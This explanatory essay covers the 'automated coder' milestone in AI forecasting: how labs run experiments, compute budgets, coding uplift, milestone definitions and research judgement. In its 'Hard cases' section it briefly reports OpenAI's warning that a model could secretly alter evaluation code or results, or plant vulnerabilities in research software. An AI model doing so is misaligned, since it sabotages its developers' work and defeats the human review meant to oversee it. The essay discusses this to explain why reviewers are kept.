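# The automated coder: AI that can build any experiment but need not know which ones to run

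## How an AI company turns an idea into a tested result

An automated coder is an AI system that can do all the coding at a leading AI company. It need not have research judgement, the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts the future of AI. It named the milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of how AI systems might take over AI research. Its forecasters expect a real automated coder to have some research judgement, though perhaps much less than the best human researchers.

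AI companies improve their models largely by experiment. Someone has an idea for a better training method, writes the code for it and tries it on a small model, and the company adopts the idea if it works. How much an automated coder would change this process depends on what the steps other than coding involve and what they cost.

### One experiment from start to finish

A large language model learns by predicting text. A training program gives it a batch of text, measures the error in its predictions (the "loss"), and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its "parameters") to reduce the loss. The rule for making these adjustments is called the optimiser. Suppose a researcher suspects that changing the optimiser would let a model reach the same loss after training on less text.

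Leading companies publish little about tests of this kind. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a rare detailed account of how Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open AI models, built a small language model called SmolLM3. Most of the steps also apply to the optimiser.

The researcher starts by choosing which idea to test. The alternatives to the optimiser include cleaner data and a different internal layout for the model, and nobody knows beforehand which will work. The researcher has to guess how large the gain might be and whether it would hold in a model hundreds of times more expensive to train, since many changes that help a small model do nothing for a big one.

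The researcher then designs the test. Hugging Face starts with a baseline, a set-up that already works, and modifies it. Engineers call such a test an ablation. They usually change one thing at a time, so here both versions of the small model get the same text in the same order and differ only in the optimiser. The researcher also decides in advance how to compare them and estimates what the comparison will cost. Careful coding afterwards cannot fix an unfair comparison, such as one where the team has spent months tuning the old optimiser's settings and only an afternoon tuning the new one's.

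Researchers also choose the size of the test model. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and trained on 11 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which language models read text. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the team ran its tests mainly on a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 45 billion tokens. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so one small test needs about 1/730 of the compute of the full run. Companies test on small models to save this compute, but a small model is only a stand-in for the full one.

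Next someone writes the code. For the optimiser, this means changing the part of the training program that adjusts the parameters, adding a switch between the old rule and the new one, and recording enough measurements to compare the two runs later. AI systems have changed this step more visibly than any other.

The coding seldom ends when the run starts. Hugging Face says that published research shows only what worked, and leaves out the late-night fixes to the program that feeds text to the model, the sudden jumps in loss, and a subtle bug in how the work was split across chips. Even the final run can go wrong. A summary of the playbook, *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, reports that the team had to restart SmolLM3's training after 1 trillion tokens.

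When the two small runs finish, the researcher compares them. Suppose the new optimiser reached the old one's final loss with 10% less text. That may be a real gain or luck, since two runs of the same program from different random starting points also end with slightly different losses. A new method can also be worth adopting if it only matches the old one's performance. Hugging Face tested a variant of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to earlier ones, and adopted it because it matched the standard version while using less memory.

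Finally, the researcher decides whether to drop the idea, repeat the test, or move to a larger model. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, companies often call the experimental runs before a final training run "derisking runs". If the optimiser keeps its advantage as the models grow, the company uses it to train its next big model. If the advantage shrinks, the researcher has to work out why, and that question starts the cycle again.

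### Engineering and research

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. For the optimiser, choosing the question, reading the result and deciding what to do next are research, while writing the code and getting the run to finish are engineering. Designing the test is mostly research, though a good design depends on knowing what the software and the chips can do.

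In practice the two jobs overlap, most clearly in debugging. If the loss jumps halfway through the run with the new optimiser, the cause could be a bug or a real weakness of the method. If it is a weakness, "fixing" the jump would hide what the experiment was meant to find. Telling the two apart requires guessing the cause, testing the guess and interpreting the result, which is the research cycle on a smaller scale.

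Anthropic treats diagnosing a crash as engineering in one example and as research in another. As evidence of Claude's engineering, it describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it had isolated the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. But when Anthropic studied how well Claude steers research, one of its examples of an open-ended research problem was finding out why a training run kept crashing.

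Another of Anthropic's tests is also a borderline case. The company gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model. Claude has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks, so it rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic calls this a miniature version of an experimental research loop, and it is one, except that people have already chosen the goal and the measure of success.

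Anthropic finds that Claude's large remaining weakness, in both engineering and research, is judgement in choosing goals. A junior engineer fixes a button that someone else has reported broken, while a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. An AI system that could replace every coder at a company would therefore need some judgement to do the coders' job. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecast from a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, does not treat research judgement and software engineering as separate skills. Separating them is still useful for the optimiser experiment, because someone can write flawless code for a test that was not worth running.

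### Why a bad experiment costs money when its code is free

Experiment compute, the computing power a company sets aside for research experiments, is a large expense. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only around 10% of it went to the final training runs of the models it released. They find the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, where final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

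The rest paid for experiments, but also for generating artificial training data and for models the companies never released. The estimates have wide margins of error, and they count dollars rather than calculations. Experiments tend to get fewer calculations per dollar, because chips sit idle between runs and jobs fail or wait for debugging. Even with a generous allowance for all this, experiments take a large part of the budget.

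Experiments and debugging for SmolLM3, a tiny model by the standards of the leading companies, used over 160,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour), more than half as many as the final run. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume for the Chinese companies, that is roughly $240,000 to $480,000, enough to pay for a few hundred small tests if none failed, but not ten thousand.

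Companies keep buying more chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though that pays for serving customers as well as for research. The number of ideas to test is growing too. Anthropic reports a surge in new ideas and tools from its employees since they began working with highly capable models, far more than the company can pursue.

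Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 small tests a month, and AI systems can write the code for 1,000. Nine hundred tests have to wait. If half of the 100 that run were poor choices, the company has lost half a month of experiment compute, and 50 better tests are still in the queue. Automated coding doesn't prevent this, and it may make choosing harder because there are now ten times as many tests to choose from. Anthropic likewise says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes compute.

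People disagree about how much a shortage of computing power limits AI research. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that thinking can replace computing more readily in AI research than economists' estimates from other industries suggest. For example, a well-designed test might settle in 10 runs what a careless one would need 50 to settle. The paper is responding to the sceptical view that nobody can tell what works in machine learning without running the experiment, so past a certain point, having more AI systems write experiments makes no difference if there are no chips to run them on.

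### The measures

Forecasts of the automated coder rest on a handful of measures, and two of them are easily confused.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a company's coding. At 2x, a change to the training program that would have taken an engineer ten hours takes five. Kokotajlo's median estimate of uplift in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update was about 2x. Uplift is different from the amount of code a company produces. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

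Research speed-up is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI progress as a whole. It is normally smaller than the coding speed-up, because coding is only part of a researcher's work and researchers' work is only part of what drives progress. Kwa (2026), who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, illustrates this with an example. Coding takes half of a researcher's time, and AI multiplies the code by eight with no loss of quality. If thinking, writing and discussion go no faster, the researcher's total output rises about 2.8 times. Progress also depends on compute, which the AI assistance has not increased, so Kwa puts the research speed-up at about 1.8x. The exact figures depend on his assumptions.

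An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic, drawing on METR's measurements, reports a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The AI system may need far less than 12 hours to do a 12-hour task, and at a 50% success rate it fails half the time on tasks of that length. Kokotajlo suggests reading the horizon to mean that you are better off using the AI for much shorter coding tasks and hiring a human for much longer ones.

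The AI Futures Project calculates effective compute by multiplying the compute used in training by the efficiency of the training methods. If the new optimiser reaches the same ability with half the compute, efficiency doubles. If the company also trains with three times as much compute, effective compute increases sixfold. A successful experiment therefore raises effective compute much as extra chips would, which is how the forecasters quantify research judgement.

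Saying that two models have "the same ability", though, requires a way to measure ability. The AI Futures Project now uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. The project's August 2026 forecasting model starts from a score of 161, rising by 15 points a year, and assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. At that rate, an AI model that scores 176 is about a year of progress ahead of one that scores 161, which is a more useful way to read the gap than as a 9% improvement. However, the forecasters call the idea that training compute is a single number that determines what a model can do "increasingly fraught".

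## What counts as an automated coder

To predict from any of these measures when the automated coder will arrive, a forecaster has to know what value would count as reaching it. "Can do all the coding" is too vague to set that value, because an AI system might write every line while people correct half of them, or do everything except one job that comes up twice a year. The AI Futures Project has given two more precise definitions, which mostly agree.

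### The choice test and the productivity test

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses the newer definition, under which an AI system is an automated coder if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The older definition, in a footnote to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, is based on productivity. AI coders qualify if they could replace all the human coders in the company as it is today, and the work would go as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. They may use up to 5% of the company's compute. In the same model, the limit is only 1% for an AI that takes over the researchers' judgement, because companies now spend more human labour on coding than on thinking up and selecting experiments.

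Both definitions compare AI working alone with people working alone. Suppose a company's 400 coders would finish 1,000 coding tasks a month without AI. An AI system that finishes 1,000 a month by itself passes the productivity test. If the coders and the AI together would finish 5,000, the company would have good reason to keep all its coders, but if it had to give up either them or the AI, it could just as well give up the coders. An automated coder in this sense could replace the coding staff, even if the company would get more done by keeping them.

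A company that cared only about speed would usually reach the same verdict in both tests. One reason it might not is that the tests can compare the AI with staff at different dates. The productivity test uses today's staff in today's company, while the choice test uses the staff at the time of the choice, who may by then depend on AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as editing files and running programs), gives a sense of how far this has gone. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues whose experiments wouldn't run, and one team has stopped holding them. If OpenAI gave up its agents tomorrow, its engineers would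 probably do worse for a while than engineers who had never had any. An AI system could therefore pass the choice test while still falling short in the productivity test.

Cost is another possible difference, because only the productivity test limits compute. The limit looks generous. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, and 5% of that is $2.5 billion, or roughly $10 million per working day. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's November sequel to its September report, puts the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. So $10 million a day would cover about 4,000 researchers at the median, or about 430 at the 90th percentile. Replacing a whole coding staff might take much more compute than helping one does, but for now agents seem to be limited more by their abilities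 than by their price.

OpenAI has also asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, a question close to the choice test. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts the number of respondents at 101.

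To pass the choice test, the agents would have to be worth as much as all of the company's software engineers. A team that gives up 40% of its people still has the other 60% working with the agents. If output is proportional to headcount, the answer implies that one person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people without them. This is an estimate of uplift, not of how well the agents would work alone. The teams also include people who aren't coders, and people are more willing to give up colleagues in a survey than in practice.

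### From the superhuman coder to the automated coder

The forecasters used to predict a much harder milestone, the "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the dates for it in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. A company has a superhuman coder if, with 5% of its compute, it can run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent on average finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed here means the time taken to finish a task, so an agent that tried fewer approaches that failed could qualify without thinking or typing 30 times as fast.

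For a company with 400 research engineers, that means 12,000 agents, each doing in one hour what takes the best engineer 30 hours. Together they would produce 900 times the output of 400 engineers as good as the company's best. An automated coder only has to match the real staff, using the same 5% of compute, which ten thousand slow agents could do.

Lifland and Jurkovic's definition of a superhuman coder already left out research judgement. The coder must be able to implement experiments in any researcher's specialty, but it doesn't have to think them up or decide which come first. They still expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research judgement of the median researcher at a frontier company.

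By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had made the automated coder its main coding milestone. The only explanation, in a footnote, is that it has "a weaker efficiency requirement". The rest of the model suggests why this might be an advantage. The first stage ends when AI takes over the coding, and the second ends when AI also matches the best human researcher's judgement. During the second stage, the forecasters expect further improvements in coding to matter less and less, because the company runs short of compute for experiments. A company with 900 times the coding labour it needs would run short of compute long before it had used the surplus, so the first stage more naturally ends when AI can first replace the coding staff.

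Estimates of how much earlier the weaker milestone should come are guesswork. Lifland and Jurkovic had listed the gaps between the superhuman coder and AI systems that would max out a research engineering benchmark, and one of them was cost and speed. Lifland's median for crossing that gap was 6.9 months at the 2024 rate of progress, with an 80% interval from one month to four years. Jurkovic's median was 6 months. Part of the gap still applies to the automated coder, since it has a compute budget. But the superhuman coder and the automated coder are different milestones, and anyone comparing the dates the group forecast in 2025 and 2026 has to allow for that.

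### OpenAI's own lines

OpenAI uses different milestones. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the capabilities that call for extra safeguards, has two levels for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches "High" when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can improve itself, with AI research fully automated. OpenAI's two signs of this are an agent that surpasses human research scientists and a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.

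The automated coder falls between these levels. At High, a researcher with an excellent assistant is still part of a human team, and the company could still need all its engineers. Critical goes beyond coding by the first sign, because a research scientist also chooses experiments. By the second sign, an automated coder with poor judgement could reach Critical too, but only if coding alone made progress five times as fast.

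OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for two models released in November, has a chapter on the tests for the High level. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's descriptions of five self-improvement tests. In one, the model gets the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and has to find the cause. In another, it has to write a small program that speeds up a calculation on an OpenAI chip without changing the output. The other three involve training: cutting the time a small language model needs to reach a set accuracy, improving a trained model at a given task within fixed limits on time and compute, and building a model from competition data.

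In all five, people have already chosen the goal and how to score it, as in Anthropic's test of speeding up a training program. The training tests let the model decide what to try next, so they involve some judgement about experiments, but on a scale small enough that a bad choice matters little.

In its September report, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached a further milestone, the "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. The company next aims to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028.

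The intern does broader work than the automated coder, since a research task can include analysing results as well as writing code, so the two don't belong on a single scale. But the intern needs people to define its tasks and step in when it goes wrong, so a company would still need its engineers even if it ran a thousand interns of this kind. OpenAI found that over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

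### Hard cases

**AI writes nearly all the code, and people review it.** The AI isn't an automated coder if, without the reviewers, faulty code would get into the training runs and slow the project to below the pace of a human staff. The share of code that AI writes, which companies like to report, doesn't settle this. At present the reviewers' work seems to matter. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that assignments which look finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. Finding and fixing those mistakes is part of coding, even when AI wrote the original code.

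Reviewers may also be there to catch sabotage. In a passage of the system card that Zvi quotes, OpenAI warns that a model could alter evaluation code or results, or introduce vulnerabilities into research software, in contributions that look like ordinary work. Suppose an AI system codes as well as the engineers but might occasionally do this. It passes the productivity test because the work goes just as fast, but it may fail the choice test because a sensible company might rather be slow than train its next model with code that nobody has read. Lifland and colleagues say they assume in their forecasts that companies go as fast as technically feasible. On that assumption, the AI system counts as an automated coder, and the company's caution affects only how it uses the system.

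**AI does everything except one rare kind of debugging.** Suppose it can't find a fault that turns up twice a year in the way thousands of chips exchange numbers. A literal reading of "all the coding" rules this system out. Under the productivity test, whether it qualifies depends on how much the fault sets the company back when no human can fix it. The AI's speed at everything else may make up for the fault if it can restart from an earlier saved copy of the model and lose a week, but not if the fault permanently blocks the company's main training run.

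A real company could easily keep five specialists and dismiss the other 395 coders. It would then have nearly everything an automated coder offers without having one, so most of the effects on research could come well before the milestone itself.

The exception would have to be very narrow for this to work, and today's exceptions are wide. In OpenAI's latest figures, agents working on their own succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar gives 43% for building research infrastructure. These rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over, so they don't measure performance on a standard set of tasks. A forecaster could learn little about replacement from an average across them, because human coders would still be needed for the tasks agents do worst.

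**The company has no coders, but it has managers who understand code.** A reader of the August 2026 update described this case in a comment on the AI Futures Project's site, distinguishing two ways of working. In the first, a programmer plans a component and has AI implement it in a codebase the programmer has set up. In the second, a manager says what the system should do and leaves the planning, set-up and implementation to AI. The reader thought "code-savvy managers" might soon be able to work in the second way, and asked where a company without coders would get them.

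If the managers plan components and read the code for errors, they are still doing the coders' work. A fair version of either test has to remove that work as well as the people who did it. The managers may say what they want and judge whether the result serves the research, since researchers do that now, but they may not design the software.

Where future managers would come from matters less, because in the productivity test the AI arrives in today's company, where plenty of people learned to code without it. A company actually facing the choice would have to think about the next ten years, and might keep some engineers just so that someone could take over from the current managers.

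**The researcher's instructions are vague.** Human coders receive much of their work this way. "Try the new optimiser on the small model" leaves open what to record, which settings to carry over from the old optimiser and what to do if the run crashes overnight. A researcher who has to spell all this out is doing part of the coding, so an automated coder must be able to fill in the gaps about as well as current engineers do. OpenAI's research intern, by contrast, only needs to handle well-defined tasks.

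Lifland and Jurkovic treated this as a separate step. They first imagined an AI system that can handle large codebases when it has clear instructions and automatic tests of its work. They then removed the tests and replaced the instructions with a vague description of what the project should deliver. Lifland's median estimate for the time between the first system and one that could work under these conditions was 6 months at the 2024 rate of progress, and Jurkovic's was 3 months. The paper's combined estimate for two professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch was about 18 months. The 80% intervals run from a couple of weeks to several years.

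Some gaps in a vague instruction are also research questions. For example, how long to tune the new optimiser's settings is a coding detail, but it also affects whether the comparison is fair. Epoch AI's classification of AI research work, which OpenAI used to sort its agents' output, puts research ideas and engineering specifications in one phase called "design". An automated coder needs to be good at the specifications, which requires some idea of what the experiment is for.

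### Does speeding people up show that AI can replace them?

Lifland and colleagues now prefer to forecast when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating coding uplift to the level they associate with the milestone, which Kokotajlo estimates at about 20x. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's site objected that uplift is the wrong kind of evidence because it is a multiplier on human coders, and any multiple of zero coders is still zero. The reader thought evidence of AI working independently should count for much more than evidence of people working faster.

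Suppose AI does a share *s* of the coding instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. Uplift is then 1/(1 − *s*), which is 2x if AI does half the work, 20x if it does 95%, and 100x if it does 99%. Even at 100x, people still do a hundredth of the work, and if the project can't go on without that hundredth, dismissing them stops it. In this simple picture, no finite uplift is enough for AI to replace people.

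A reply on the same page defends the method on the grounds that AI has already begun to take on more of the coding and will continue smoothly until it can do all of it, so uplift is a valid proxy for how close AI is to working alone. The arithmetic can't refute this, because it is a claim about how AI will develop. People may be left with fewer tasks while AI also gets better at those tasks. By the time uplift reaches 20x, AI might be able to do the last twentieth of the work as well, though more slowly than a person would.

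Some evidence supports this. According to OpenAI, its agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, without human help, rose from 13% in March to 35% in October 2026, while researchers came to use agents far more. So help and independence have been growing together. That doesn't show that both will be complete at the same time, and the reply gives no reason why independence should come at 20x rather than at 10x or 200x.

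The forecasters' own figures imply that an AI system could be able to replace the human coders while they are still well worth keeping. In the productivity test, an AI system working alone qualifies once it matches the human coders working without it. If uplift is about 20x by then, coders and AI together work about 20 times as fast as the coders would without AI, and dismissing the coders would lose most of that speed. The productivity test uses the company as it is today, while the uplift is for a later company with more chips, so the loss would be smaller than these numbers suggest, but still large enough to justify keeping the coders.

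In the same discussion, a commenter thought the error could go either way. Programmers' uplift might stall once the easy gains run out, while managers get so much from AI that they stop asking employees for software well before uplift reaches the 32x in the full forecasting model. Or the best programmers' uplift might go far past 32x before any manager is ready to turn to AI first.

Forecasters must also choose which kind of uplift to extrapolate. In a survey of how people use AI at work, METR (2026) separated "speed" uplift, the difference in how long tasks take, from "value" uplift, which depends on what respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. An engineer who uses AI to build a dashboard in ten minutes instead of a day works much faster, but the company gains nothing if nobody wanted the dashboard. A company deciding whether to give up its engineers or its AI would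 care about value, so forecasters who use speed uplift to predict that choice may expect the milestone too early.

More direct evidence would come from people who can't code. One suggestion in the discussion is to find out how much coding experience employees had at small companies that have successfully released software. Another is to measure how much code production rises when a company adds staff who aren't coders, and whether that effect is accelerating. Success at a small company wouldn't prove that an automated coder had arrived, because a small company's app is very different from the software that trains a frontier model on thousands of chips. But it would be evidence about what AI can do without programmers, which data on faster programmers can't provide.

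## What research judgement is, and whether it comes apart from coding

Researchers at a company with an automated coder would keep their jobs as long as they chose experiments better than the AI did. The AI Futures Project calls this skill "research taste" and divides it into setting research directions, selecting experiments, and learning from the results.

Suppose two teams have the same automated coder, which writes flawless code, and enough chips for 20 small tests a month each. The first team works on the optimiser because it worked on the optimiser last year. The second looks at its model's mistakes, finds that most of them come from poor training data, and changes direction. It has dozens of possible data tests to choose from, and it skips those of changes that would probably help only small models. When a new filter for bad text makes the model worse, the second team checks whether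 the idea was wrong or the filter threw away too much, and tries a gentler version. The first team would have dropped the filter. The second team learns more from the same amount of compute.

An early forecasting model by Lifland, set out in *Pseudocode for the model*, quantifies the selection part of research judgement. It starts with a pool of 10,000 experiments, each with an expected gain in efficiency and a time needed to design, code, run and analyse it. A team with judgement *T* draws *T* experiments at random and runs the one with the highest expected gain relative to time.

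Suppose that half of the experiments yield no efficiency gain, 40% yield a gain of 1% and 10% yield 5%, and that all take equally long. A team with *T* = 1 gains 0.9% per experiment on average, and a team with *T* = 4 gains about 2.3%. After 20 experiments, the first team can expect to be about 20% more efficient, and the second about 58%. The model favours the better team by assuming that it always recognises the best of its four candidates. It also leaves out the choice of research direction, since both teams draw from the same pool of experiments.

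### A number for judgement

The AI Futures Project's current model measures judgement without a pool of experiments. It uses value per experiment, which is how much a researcher's chosen experiments improve the company's software on average. The median researcher at the company scores 1, and scores follow a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies the score by the same factor. In the December 2025 version, the top researcher is better than 999 out of 1,000, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and scores 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies the score by roughly 1.5. If the median researcher's experiments each saved 1% of compute, the top researcher's would each save 3.7%.

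The model puts AI systems on the same scale, and each tenfold increase in effective compute raises an AI system's judgement by a fixed number of standard deviations. In the model, the AI replaces every researcher it outperforms, and the company's overall judgement is the average across the remaining researchers and the AIs that replaced the others. An AI system that is better than only a tenth of the researchers therefore changes the average little. Once it has overtaken most of them, the company's judgement rises almost as fast as the AI's.

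In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Lifland raised the top researcher's score from 3.7 to 4. He also raised, by about a tenth, his estimate of how fast AI judgement improves. His reason was a then-unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. Kokotajlo already had the top score at 4, and Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, chose 4.35. The three numbers are close, but they are not independent estimates, because Halstead used the same evaluation as Lifland.

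The older evidence is thin. For *Takeoff Forecast*, the companion to *AI 2027* that covers what happens after the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The friends estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast, including a factor of 3.25 from better selection of experiments. Before seeing the answers, the two forecasters had guessed 4 times as fast overall.

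Support for the lognormal shape comes from a survey of 12 people. If each standard deviation multiplies value by the same factor, the gain per standard deviation should be the same from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top, so the ratio between the two gains should be 1. The survey's median ratio was 1.01 if the respondents were picturing 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they were picturing 100. The fit is good, but the answers are 12 people's impressions of their colleagues, and the forecasters themselves put little weight on them.

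The survey also covers only the upper half of the range. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that the lower half has a different shape, because a company hires nobody below a certain standard. Researchers' salaries suggest the same, since the lowest are closer to the median than the highest are.

Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher, doubts that the curve continues far above the human range. If it did, an AI system nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get about 50 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher does. No human has been that far above the median, so human data can't show whether this is realistic. The forecasters reply that their model has a ceiling, which flattens the curve well above human level.

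Kwa also questions the averaging. In a company of 1,000, the three best researchers account for only about 1% of the total judgement by this measure, yet one of them may decide what the other 997 work on. The forecasters meant to replace the simple average but ran out of time. So their definition includes setting directions, but their number mostly reflects the choice of individual experiments.

### The superhuman AI researcher

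A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is an automated coder whose judgement also matches that of the best human researcher. It can do all AI research without human researchers. The AI Futures Project's test, like the productivity test for the automated coder, places the AI in a present-day AI company. The AI passes if its judgement is as good as that of a research staff whose members are all as skilled as the company's best researcher.

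The AI system may use only 1% of the company's compute for this, and it must also pass the automated coder's test within the 5% limit. For a company spending $50 billion a year on compute, 1% is $500 million. This covers only the AI's thinking, because the experiments have a separate budget. An AI system that chose experiments brilliantly might therefore fail if it had to think for too long about each one.

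Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier definition of SAR was harder to meet because it included requirements for speed and number of agents, like the superhuman coder's. The newer definition drops both requirements, as the automated coder's did.

Every SAR is by definition also an automated coder, so an SAR can't arrive before the first automated coder. This order is no evidence that judgement is the harder skill, because an AI system with superb judgement that wrote clumsy code would count as neither.

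### The case for two skills

People can be much better at research judgement than at coding, or the reverse, and companies organise their work accordingly. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the work much as Anthropic does. In their central scenario, the superhuman coder takes over the engineering while elite human scientists manage large teams of AI agents.

Their survey suggests that the best researchers stand out more for which experiments they choose than for how they carry them out. If the factors multiply, selection accounts for a factor of 3.25 in the total of 6.25, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 for everything else, including coding. But the survey asked about selection separately, so it would have produced a separate number whether or not the skills are distinct. According to Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, some employees of the big AI companies are well known for picking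 successful experiments, though the process is still unreliable.

The two skills also get different feedback. An engineer can often find out within minutes whether a program passes its tests, but a researcher may wait months to learn whether an experiment was worth running, and usually never finds out what the rejected experiments would have shown. Experts also sometimes disagree about which proposals are better. Anthropic collected researchers' scores for AI safety research proposals. When two researchers had scored the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one 83% of the time.

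However, the availability of feedback doesn't cleanly separate research judgement from coding. *TASTE*, a post about the same exercise, separates research that is easy to verify from research that is hard to verify, and predicts that AI judgement will improve quickly where a clear measure exists. The optimiser experiment has one, because it ends with two losses that anyone can compare. Some coding has no clear measure, and Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of writing secure, clean code that faithfully does what the scientist in charge intended. A training method that depends on automatic checks would leave gaps in both skills.

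How separately they improve is the hardest part to establish. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed what might stand between the first superhuman coder and their older version of the SAR, and how long human researchers would need to overcome it without help from AI or extra training compute:

| What is missing | Probability | Time needed by humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | None |
| New training tasks that need no more compute than the coder's | 25% | About 2 years |
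| New training tasks that need much more compute | 30% | About 5 years |
| A scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years |

New training tasks could include managing a team of AI coders on a large research project, or predicting the result of an experiment before it runs. A scientific advance might be needed if researchers have to learn from very few examples and today's training methods can't teach an AI to do that.

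The 15% reflects how bad people are at predicting which skills machines will find hard. Engineers and scientists may notice they are stuck and make new plans in much the same way, and differ mainly in what they know. An AI trained to be a great engineer might then need only the scientist's knowledge, which it may already have. All of these probabilities are guesses, but they imply odds of almost six to one that research judgement and coding are separate skills to some degree.

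### The case for one skill

Kwa has suggested that coding and judgement may be two ends of one range, running from small tasks to large ones. His forecasting model for METR follows this idea by treating early research judgement as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and it leaves out the later, superhuman kind. One advantage is simplicity, since his model has 8 parameters while the AI Futures Model has 33, about six of them for judgement. But it can't be used to estimate how much faster research would go once AI judgement exceeded that of the best humans.

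The idea of a single range fits how long tasks work. Kokotajlo and Lifland call a realistic picture of research "fractal" because its large loops contain smaller ones, down to a coder trying out a single feature.

Suppose the program with the new optimiser uses too much memory, and there are five possible causes that each take an hour to check. An engineer who checks them in random order takes three hours on average to find the right one, while an engineer whose first guess is always right takes one. If a month-long project contains 40 such problems, the first engineer spends 120 hours on them and the second spends 40. Choosing well what to try next is therefore part of coding fast, and it matters more on longer tasks.

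Five copies of an AI coder can check all five causes at once and finish in an hour, without having to guess well. Small checks like these use little compute, so a company can run them all instead of relying on judgement. It can't do the same with 500 training experiments when it has chips for only 100. An AI system might therefore match human coders despite having worse judgement, and the gap would show only when it started choosing experiments that need a lot of compute.

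*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* divides judgement into "strategic" taste, choosing which problem to work on, and "tactical" taste, choosing how to approach it. Debugging an optimiser constantly requires tactical taste, so an automated coder should have a good deal of it. Deciding whether the company should be working on optimisers at all requires strategic taste, which the coder's job gives it little practice in. If this is right, Kwa's range describes tactical taste well, and the case for treating research judgement and coding as separate skills rests mainly on strategic taste.

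The forecasters who model judgement separately from coding still treat the two as related. The AI Futures Project ran its model thousands of times with different settings, which it linked so that judgement tended to improve quickly in runs where coding did. In the project's August update, Halstead takes signs that human-level judgement is nearer than he had thought as evidence that human-level coding is nearer too.

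### How much judgement would the first automated coder have?

The *AI 2027* forecasts give two estimates of how good the first superhuman coder's research judgement will be. Lifland and Jurkovic expected it to be at least as good as the median researcher's. Kokotajlo and Lifland, writing in the same month, took the 25th percentile as their central case. Lifland worked on both, and the documents don't explain the difference, which suggests that any estimate of this can only be rough.

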